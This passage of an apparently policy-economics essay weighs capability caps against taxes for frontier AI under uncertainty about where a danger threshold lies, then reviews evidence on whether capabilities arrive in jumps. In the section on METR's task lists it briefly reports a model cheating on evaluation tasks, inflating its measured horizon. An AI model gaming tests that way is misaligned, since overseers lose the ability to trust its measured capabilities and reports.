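A cap at level 8 works in the example because the regulator knows the threshold is there. Under location uncertainty, the regulator knows only roughly where the threshold is. Harm would still jump at the threshold, but expected harm rises gradually because each small increase in capability adds only a small chance of crossing it. Expected harm is then a smooth curve, so the slope formula applies again.

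### From a step to a curve

Let H be the harm that follows once capability passes the threshold. Let F(q) be the probability that the threshold lies below capability level q, and let f(q) be the density, meaning the probability per unit of capability that the threshold lies right at q. Then

expected harm = H·F(q)

marginal damage = H·f(q)

and b, the slope of marginal damage, is H times the slope of the density.

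Suppose the regulator's estimate of the location follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. Marginal damage then has the same bell shape. It is close to zero at levels that are almost certainly safe, peaks at about 0.4H/s at the mean, and falls beyond it. It climbs most steeply one standard deviation below the mean, where

b ≈ 0.24H/s²

Doubling s makes the bell half as tall and twice as wide, which cuts the steepness to a quarter. With harm of 100 billion dollars, b reaches 24 when s is 1, 2.7 when s is 3, and 0.7 when s is 6. The marginal cost of restraint in the example has a slope of 1, so when s is 6, it is steeper than marginal damage at every level of capability.

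Marginal damage falls beyond the mean because the threshold has probably been crossed by then, so further restraint achieves little. With a mean of 8 and s of 3, expected harm rises at a rate of 13 billion dollars per unit at level 8 but only 8 billion at level 11. These rates are correct for a regulator that sets its rule in advance or cannot tell whether a crossing has already happened. They need to be recalculated if a crossing would be noticed immediately and none has been. Reaching level 8 safely rules out the half of the distribution below it, which raises the rate there from 13 billion dollars per unit to 27 billion. Reaching level 11 safely raises the rate there from 8 billion to 51 billion, so the fall in marginal damage is no reason to continue after a run of safe releases.

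### The worked example with an uncertain threshold

The table repeats the worked example for four degrees of uncertainty about a threshold whose expected location is 8. As before, passing the threshold causes $100 billion of harm, c is 1, and without regulation developers would go to 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Losses are in billions of dollars.

| Standard deviation of the location | Steepest b | Loss with no rule | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Best flat tax | Loss under the tax | Cap's lead |
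|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | undefined | 84 | 8 | 3.85 | 5.3 | 19 | 15 |
| 1 | 24 | 81 | 5.9 | 12 | 5.4 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 71 | 4.2 | 29 | 6.0 | 31 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 62 | 4.4 | 45 | 5.4 | 44 | −1 |

With a standard deviation of 3, the best cap is about half the expected threshold. It costs 19 billion dollars in lost value, five times as much as the cap at a known threshold, and still leaves a 10 percent chance of harm. No cap can guarantee safety any more, because under a normal distribution there is some chance that the threshold lies below any level. The best tax costs 18 billion dollars in lost value and leaves a 13 percent chance of harm. The cap's advantage over the tax shrinks from 15 billion dollars to about 2 billion.

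The slope formula predicts this quite well. Near level 4.2, b is about 2.5. With a shock variance of 4, the formula gives the cap an advantage of $3 billion, compared with $2.3 billion in the full calculation. The cap and the tax perform equally well when the standard deviation is about 4.6, and the tax does better above that.

Two things can make the cap better than the tax again. One is greater harm, because b is proportional to H. If passing the threshold did 1,000 billion dollars of harm, the cap would do better by 11 billion dollars, even with a standard deviation of 3. If the harm were truly catastrophic, a tax would do better only if the regulator were very unsure where the threshold lies.

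A cap also does better when everyone knows that some level is safe. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 3 and 13, a spread about as wide as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. At level 3, expected marginal damage jumps from zero to 10 billion dollars per unit, while the next unit of capability is worth only 7 billion on average. The best cap is therefore at 3. It prevents all the harm and loses 26.5 billion dollars, while the best flat tax loses about 32 billion. A regulator that cannot find the threshold may still be able to identify a level below it, and in this case that knowledge more than doubles the cap's lead over the tax.

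### Pizer's smeared threshold

Pizer noticed the same effect in climate policy, which is why his simulations placed the catastrophe at a known temperature. He illustrated the effect with a thought experiment about his damage curve. The curve bends sharply at three degrees of warming, where the loss is 1.3 percent of world output, and reaches 45 percent at six degrees. A quadratic curve can match the loss at six degrees only if the loss at three degrees is already 20 percent.

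Pizer then made the location of the bend uncertain, with a standard deviation of three degrees. With 95 percent probability, it lay between three degrees below and nine degrees above the preindustrial temperature, so the world might already have passed it or might not reach it this century. When he averaged over the possible locations, expected damage looked much like the quadratic curve, because uncertainty about the location "smears" the nonlinearity. He concluded that a cap can do better than a tax only if there is a threshold at a known location, and that taxes do better when the location is unknown.

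The thought experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Pizer never ran his full model with the smeared curve. Taxes won easily in his simulations with quadratic damages, but those damages reached only about 5 percent of output at six degrees. With a quadratic curve that reaches 45 percent, marginal damage rises several times as steeply up to about three degrees. Taxes might still win there, but the milder simulations do not establish it. Either policy can win in the worked example, where the cap does better than the tax at a standard deviation of 3 and worse at 6.

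Uncertainty about the threshold's location also raises expected harm at low capability levels, where it would be zero if the threshold were known. In the worked example, stopping at level 5 is safe if the threshold is known to be at 8, but carries 16 billion dollars of expected harm if that estimate has a standard deviation of 3. This uncertainty therefore weakens the case for choosing a cap over a tax, but strengthens the case for stopping well short of the expected threshold.

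### When the rule acts on computing power

A precursor adds a second source of uncertainty. In Pizer's model, between 50 and 78 percent of emitted carbon dioxide may stay in the atmosphere. Each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the planet by between 1.46 and 4.39 degrees, so a government that fixed the concentration exactly would still face a threefold range of possible warming.

A limit on computing power leaves a similar gap. If the error in predicting capability from computing power is unrelated to the location of the threshold, the two variances add. Standard deviations of 3 for the location and 2 for the prediction error combine to about 3.6. The cap's advantage in the worked example then falls from 2.3 billion dollars to 1.2 billion. Better predictions of capability would help less than they would with a known threshold, because most of the uncertainty is about where the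 threshold lies.

The conversion from one quantity to the other can matter more than the error. In Pizer's model, the energy the atmosphere traps rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling adds 4.1 watts per square metre. Suppose capability grows with computing power in the same way, with each doubling adding one unit. Then the more computing power a developer already uses, the less capability and harm another chip adds.

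If the threshold's location has a standard deviation of 3, marginal damage per unit of capability rises by nearly half between capability levels 4 and 5. But computing power doubles between those levels, so marginal damage per unit of computing power falls by about a quarter.

The marginal value of computing power falls faster for the same reason, and both changes favour a tax. A constant charge per unit of computing power amounts to a charge on capability that doubles with every unit. Without the regulator having to design a schedule, the tax becomes stricter as capability rises. Let p be the marginal damage per unit of capability at the target, and let a be 1.44, the factor for doublings (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Near the target, the charge on capability rises with slope p/a, so developers respond to a shock u by moving

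x = u/(c + p/a)

instead of u/c. Putting this into the formula for the net gain shows that a cap beats the tax only if

b > c + 2p/a

In the example, b is about 2.5 and the right-hand side is about 9, so a flat tax on computing power does slightly better than the cap. The tax loses 28.6 billion dollars, compared with 29.1 billion under the cap and 31.4 billion under a flat tax on capability. With a standard deviation of 1, b is about 9 near the best cap and the right-hand side is about 7, so the cap still does better. If the threshold's location is known and computing power predicts capability exactly, the step in harm is still a step when measured in computing power, so converting from capability to computing power gives no reason to abandon a cap.

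These figures assume that capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. They would change if it rose faster or slower than that, or if better methods kept shifting the relation between the two. But they mean that evidence of steep marginal damage per unit of capability is not enough to justify capping computing power rather than taxing it.

### Cooperation around an uncertain threshold

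The analysis so far has assumed that a single regulator sets the rule. When several governments or companies each decide how much to hold back, a known threshold can keep them cooperating without a regulator, because each can see that its defection would bring disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold such cooperation can survive.

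Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost 15 euros. Each player first announced a target for the group and a non-binding pledge, then chose once how many chips to buy.

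In one version of the game the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the other four it was equally likely to be anywhere within a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had chosen. The group of students always did best by buying enough chips to reach the top of the range.

Cooperating is also in each player's own interest only if the range is narrow. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, its 1-euro price minus the 5 cents it would have returned. If the others contribute their share and the range is R chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of losing 15 euros by 1/R. Contributing the chip is worthwhile if 15/R is more than 0.95, so R must be below about 15.8. The theory therefore predicted cooperation with a range of 10 chips and none with a range of 20.

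| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, and that version did not differ statistically significantly from the one with a known threshold. With a range of 20 or 30 chips, every group suffered the loss. In the widest version, only one group reduced its chance of loss, by 7 percent. People still contributed in the wide ranges, where the theory predicted they would stop altogether, but they contributed too little.

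*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the change as a shift from a coordination game, where each player does best to cooperate if enough others do, back to a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best to defect whatever the others do. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. In the earlier experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players cooperated to avoid a threshold even when they did not know how bad crossing it would be. If the same holds for AI, disagreement about which system would be dangerous is a bigger obstacle to joint restraint than disagreement about how much damage a dangerous system would do.

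Countries and companies interact repeatedly, and research may narrow their uncertainty about the threshold along the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 dollars, could contribute up to 4 dollars a round, and lost 90 percent of what remained if the group's total contributions fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, and others knew only that it was between 0 and 240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either 84–156 dollars or 108–132 dollars.

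The narrower warning increased cooperation and lowered the chance of disaster, although not reliably, while the wider one did not help. Hurlstone and colleagues had suspected that cooperation might collapse early, while uncertainty was still large, leaving too little time to recover. One encouraging finding from their review of earlier experiments is that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

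Frontier AI differs from both experiments in two ways. One player could make up for another's missing chips, but a single reckless developer can take frontier capability past the threshold however careful the others are. The players also bore the whole loss themselves, while a developer bears only part of the harm it causes, which makes uncertainty about the threshold's location more damaging. In the worked example, a developer that can lose at most 10 billion dollars, out of 100 billion in total harm, passes a known threshold in only about 11 percent of cases. When the location is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3, it passes in nearly 60 percent, because each further unit of capability adds at most 1.3 billion dollars to its own expected loss. With no liability, it would pass in 71 percent. Fear of the threshold, or of being sued after crossing it, therefore does little to restrain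 developers unless they know fairly well where it lies.

### Choosing a rule without probabilities

All of these calculations assume that the regulator has a probability for every possible location of the threshold, but it may not. Weitzman advises leaning toward a cap when the slopes are uncertain, and the formula behind this advice depends only on the average slope of marginal damage.

An unlikely but very steep curve can therefore determine whether a cap or a tax is better. If there is a 10 percent chance that b is 25 and a 90 percent chance that it is zero, its average is 2.5. With c at 1 and a shock variance of 4, the cap is better by 3 billion dollars on average, even though the tax would do better nine times out of ten. The same reasoning applies to AI, but it requires a probability for the steep case.

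A cap protects Weitzman's cautious planner against surprises in how developers respond, but not against misjudging where the threshold lies. Suppose the regulator believes the threshold's expected location is 8 and sets the best cap or tax for a standard deviation of 3. If the expected location is really 5, capability passes the threshold in about 39 percent of cases under either rule.

Brian Hill's *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* compares policies by their highest expected total cost across all the probability distributions that the evidence allows, rather than by their expected cost under a single distribution. By this measure, the best cap is strictly better than the best tax if the evidence only sets bounds on the cost of restraint, the slope of the marginal cost is known only to be positive, and a tax could produce a range of outcomes.

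The reasoning starts from the case in which restraint is as expensive as the evidence allows. In that case, a tax that produces the same restraint as the cap does no better than the cap. But the evidence may also allow the marginal cost of restraint to follow the same high path almost up to the level of the tax and then level off. Developers facing the tax would then keep cutting back long after the harm they avoid has become smaller than the value they give up, while under the cap they would cut back only as far as the rule requires. Hill's regulator therefore fears excessive restraint rather than catastrophe.

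When the evidence supports some probabilities but not a full set, Hill compares two kinds of spread. The first, σ, is the standard deviation of restraint under the tax. The second, ε, is the additional range over which average restraint could vary, for which the evidence gives no probabilities. In the first section's example, with c at 2, b at 1 and σ at 1, the tax is better by 0.5 when ε is zero. If the evidence puts no lower bound above zero on the slope of the cost, the tax's advantage disappears when ε reaches 1, and the cap is better by at least 1.5 when ε is 2. If the evidence shows that the slope is at least 1, the result no longer guarantees that the cap is better.

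Hill argues that no such lower bound exists for climate policy. Hill contacted 14 of the relevant chapter's 16 lead authors in the latest report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Five replied, and the lead author for the section on these costs knew of no established results on the slope. This part of the argument applies well to AI, because a regulator would need a lower bound on how fast the marginal cost of restraint rises for a technology whose value is hard to know before it exists. Hill's treatment of harm applies less well, because it uses smooth damage curves on which marginal damage always falls as restraint increases. Such curves exclude a step, and they fit a smeared threshold only at capability levels below the mean.

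Kang assumes even less curvature. In the version closest to Weitzman's problem, each unit of restraint avoids the same amount of harm, which would ordinarily make a tax ideal. As before, the danger is that restraint may be most valuable when it is expensive.

Suppose a tax makes developers hold back by 6 units when restraint is cheap and by 2 when it is expensive, and both are equally likely. If each unit of restraint always avoids 10 billion dollars of harm, the tax avoids 40 billion on average. But if each unit avoids 20 billion when restraint is expensive and nothing when it is cheap, the tax avoids only 20 billion on average. A rule that always requires 4 units avoids 40 billion on average under either assumption. Kang's best rule fixes restraint at the quantity where its expected marginal cost equals the average harm avoided per unit.

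This guarantee has a drawback when the feared pattern does not occur, because developers hold back by the same amount whether they lose a little or a lot by doing so. It also depends on the regulator knowing the average harm, which for AI may be as hard to estimate as anything else. In a related model, many people each choose how much to do of something that benefits others, and the regulator knows the highest and lowest benefit a unit could bring. The best policy is then a subsidy with two rates. If the highest possible benefit is large enough, the subsidy works as a minimum quantity, and people can still choose to do more. Kang stresses that the case for a fixed quantity describes what a regulator would choose if it wanted the best worst case, and does not show that regulators ought to want this. A government that cares about average outcomes has no reason to ignore the probabilities it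 has, even rough ones.

### Limits that change with what people learn

A regulator may be able to learn where the threshold lies before it has to choose a policy. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 3, learning exactly where it lies before setting the cap would reduce the expected loss from 29 billion dollars to about 7 billion. That reduction is nearly ten times the difference in expected loss between the cap and the tax, so a rule that leaves time to learn could matter far more than choosing between them.

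In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, and by waiting, which means keeping it at its present scale and learning more about it over time. Scaling up is risky because it cannot be reversed, but waiting delays the benefits.

The technology in their model is either good, so that more of it always helps society, or bad, so that more always does harm. One firm controls its scale and knows at least as much as the regulator, but is more willing to take risks, either because part of the harm falls on others or because the firm would capture an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator can impose any system of charges, including ones that depend on the whole path the firm has taken.

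The rule with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the scale of the technology and charges nothing below the cap, which it can raise as new information arrives. The right cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, based only on what it knows.

No rule can do better than this direct control if the firm knows no more than the regulator. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower than the limit. If it likes risk more than society does, it will slow down only on news bad enough that society would want it to slow down too, so its private knowledge can only improve on the regulator's plan. The effect of a tax would depend on how strongly the firm wants to expand, which the regulator does not know.

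Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule among those with the best guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later if it had not committed to it in advance. A firm cannot expect to get a looser rule by speeding up or slowing down to influence the regulator. The result still holds if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, provided that this does not become easier at larger scales. In that case, slowing down gives researchers time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

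Several of the model's assumptions suit AI. Developers know more about their systems than governments do, and they don't bear all the harm. Irreversibility is plausible for a system that anyone can download, but a company can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers. The model has a single firm, so it leaves out races between developers and between countries. Its central uncertainty is also whether the technology is good or bad, not the level at which a mostly useful technology becomes dangerous.

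Reaching capability level 8 safely shows that the threshold is not below 8. But unless warning signs would appear before the threshold, this is no reassurance about the next step, which now looks more dangerous than it did at the start. A speed limit on capability growth helps with an unknown threshold if warnings come before the harm, or if the extra time lets tests and research locate the threshold without crossing it. Otherwise, the limit delays the harm without making it less likely.

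Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They argue for the form of the rule but leave open how fast AI should advance, where the limits should be and who should enforce them. In practice, the limit would probably apply to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. It would then protect against an unknown threshold only if no single permitted increase in computing power could produce a sudden leap in capability.

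## Whether AI capabilities arrive in jumps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that more computing power sometimes produces sudden leaps in the capability of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They listed abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' results.

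The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, for example, got almost no addition, subtraction or multiplication problems right. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, performance rose well above chance once training used about 20 billion trillion operations, and kept improving with scale.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring produced the jump. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 6 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 41 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 81 percent of the time. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like suddenly learning to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues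 gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

Later work still found some jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain point, even with smooth scoring. Loss falls quite predictably as training uses more computing power, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the ability to do useful tasks is less predictable.

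### Tasks with many steps

Partial credit can be the wrong way to measure harm, because an attack that fails at its last stage may do no damage. Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed. The whole task succeeds 12 percent of the time if each step is 90 percent reliable, 36 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and 82 percent if each is 99 percent reliable. One more percentage point of reliability per step adds about 3 points to the task's chance of success when reliability is near 90 percent, and about 16 points when it is near 99 percent. Expected harm could therefore rise steeply even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying progress is smooth.

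The steepness depends on what counts as an equal step in capability. Going from 90 to 95 percent reliability halves the failure rate, but going from 95 to 99 percent cuts it to a fifth. Each row of the table halves the failure rate of the row above.

| Failure rate per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0% |
| 5% | 36% | 0% |
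| 2.5% | 60% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.31% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.16% | 97% | 73% |

Measured in halvings of the per-step error rate, a longer task becomes possible later but not more suddenly. Going from 10 percent success to 90 percent takes about four and a half halvings, whether the task has 20 steps or 200.

Expected harm therefore rises quite steeply, but without a jump. If completing the task causes $100 billion of harm and one unit of capability is one halving, b peaks at about 15. With c at 1, as in the earlier example, that favours a cap by a wide margin. Uncertainty about how reliable the steps need to be would make expected harm rise less steeply, just as uncertainty about a threshold's location does.

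Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. With ten independent tries at the 20-step task, the chance of at least one success rises from 11 to 73 to 99 percent as the failure rate per step falls from 20 to 10 to 5 percent. The capability therefore arrives much more like a jump for an attacker who can fail with little loss and without being noticed.

In real tasks, though, a system that notices its own mistakes can recover from a failed step, and steps that fail for the same reason are not independent. Still, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

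### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning and computer security attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

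The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, it doubled about every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the recent period, so changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version, introduced in November, that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

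If each extra hour of work brings the same chance of a fatal mistake, doubling the horizon is the same as halving that chance. At the latest pace, success on a given task would then take about 16 months to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. That is fast compared with the pace of legislation, but it is not sudden. Individual tasks can go from failure to success more quickly than the average, though. On tasks of around two hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

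AI capabilities began growing faster around 2024, but no single model leapt far ahead. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. By August 2025, several developers had trained models using far more computing power than was used for GPT-4, and none of those training runs had produced a very large jump.

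The biggest well-documented step since then came in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve. That is 1.3 doublings, a little over twice as many as the trend since 2023 predicts for that period. Cotra forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March judged this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the step could plausibly have been very large or almost nothing.

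The old tasks were too short to measure long time horizons well. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, and whether a regulator found a jump in that model could have depended on the scoring rule.

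An apparent jump in time horizon may also come from how the scale is built. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated how hard the 228 tasks are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to jump as its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

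METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow has proved more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

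The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a similar measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the doubling time for computer security tasks at about eight months. It also found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from less than 5 percent in late 2023 to more than 40 percent, a large increase spread over about two years.

### Capability across many tests

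The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than three dozen tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs scores on at least four of these tests to be rated. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The index shows something close to a jump in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the record-setting models without reasoning, which gained 6 points a year, and those with it, which gained 14. On that release date, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

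One of those first models, o1-mini, beat the previous record by 6.6 points. Its successor, o1, added another 6 points three months later. The frontier had gained as much in half a year as it would have in about two years at the earlier rate.

After that, the steps became small. The next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each added 0.3 to 3.2 points, and typically about 2, which is less than two months of progress at the new rate. The 90 percent interval around a recent model's score is about 6 points wide, so most of these steps are too small to measure with confidence.

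Even the date of the change depends on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Epoch AI found the change in only three of the four capability measures it examined, and most of the evidence came from programming and mathematics.

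There may have been a second change since. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch's tests had shown no recent speedup as of August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's progress with unusual access to its data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR suspects that AI's own contribution to research explains much of the speedup, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

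The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about Anthropic alone rather than the frontier. In Epoch's table, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and ahead at the end. Some of its acceleration may therefore be catching up, which raises Anthropic's best score without raising the frontier's.

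All these comparisons assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same increase in capability anywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that this is not true of any existing measure, so there is no definite answer to whether a model is a "big leap" or a small increment. A straight line on Epoch's index is therefore not evidence that marginal damage is constant.

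### Steps and the distance to a danger level

Suppose a government decided that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. A model with a horizon of 40 hours is 5.6 doublings short of that threshold, or about 20 months at the most recent pace. A step like the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would cover less than a quarter of that distance, which leaves time for several tests along the way.

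If the danger level were a month of work, about 170 hours, the same step would cover 60 percent of the distance, and two such steps would pass it. The estimates of how long tasks take people could also be off by about as much as the step. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92, which puts the month-long level between 3 and 12 months away. If the horizon is really 92 hours, a single release could cross that level.

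A regulator that tests each model only after training would learn too late that the model had crossed the dangerous capability level. To prevent this, it has to stop developers as soon as the next step could reach that level. With steps of 1.3 doublings, this can mean giving up as much as four and a half months of progress that would have been safe. Allowing smaller increases in computing power, and testing after each one, would reduce this loss.

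The distance may be longer for work that is hard to check. METR's new tasks included designing evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the AI-written evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers improve models by rewarding them for correct results, which works well in programming and mathematics but less well where success is not clearly defined. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led Epoch's index.

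*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

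If the harm requires months of unsupervised work in an organisation, those internal figures are the better guide, and the danger level is further off than METR's horizons suggest. But some harmful tasks are easy to check. Software for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, so developers or attackers can train and test for it as they would for ordinary programming.

### Gains after training

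A forecast based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, can miss improvements made after the original training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it scored 133.1 on Epoch's index. A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by training the same underlying model to reason, which scored 139.7. Such training uses far less computing power than the original run, yet the 6.6-point gain matched the amount by which o1-mini had raised the frontier. Alibaba's two versions of Qwen3 from July 2025 are the same size, but the one that reasons before answering scored 5.7 points higher.

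Using more computation on each answer also helps, though by less. OpenAI sells Pro versions of several models that do this. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than the standard GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5, a gain equal to two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Anyone who can run a model can use more computation on each answer, so this gain can come after a regulator has approved the model.

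Prompts and tools also affect test results. Before its main test, METR chooses the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, then adjusts that software on a smaller set of tasks to remove spurious failures. Users make similar adjustments and have more time to do so. A test at release therefore measures the model together with the tools available at the time.

In the earlier sections, predictions of capability from training compute were as likely to be too high as too low. Improvements made after training mostly push capability above the prediction, because people keep the tools and prompts that help and drop the rest. A forecast from training compute is therefore closer to a floor than to an average, and a cap that relies on it needs to be set below the level that would otherwise be best.

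The margin also shrinks as methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. In the earlier example, each doubling added one unit of capability, and the best cap was 5.9 when the threshold had a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. A compute limit that held capability at 5.9 today would allow 7.9 after eighteen months, and the chance that the threshold lies below the permitted level would rise from 2 percent to 46 percent. Keeping capability at 5.9 would therefore require lowering the compute limit over time.

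Any of these improvements could come gradually. DeepSeek's came as a jump because one new method added several points at once. A regulator watching only training compute would have seen nothing unusual that month.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for comparable jumps in the history of technology, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before.

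The count shows that very large jumps happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. AI Impacts chose many of its trends because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so jumps are more common among them than they would be in a random sample. Many of the trends also have few data points, which can hide a jump or make gradual progress look like one.

By this measure, the arrival of reasoning models was a tiny jump, since it put the frontier about nine months ahead of its old trend. But a century of progress is an odd standard for a technology that moves this fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a hundred-year jump would be 300 doublings at once, and a far smaller jump could carry AI past any proposed danger level.

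A jump in performance also may not cause an equal jump in harm. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. But hundreds of aircraft dropping ordinary incendiaries on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about as many people as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August.

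## How misuse harm responds to capability in biology and computer security

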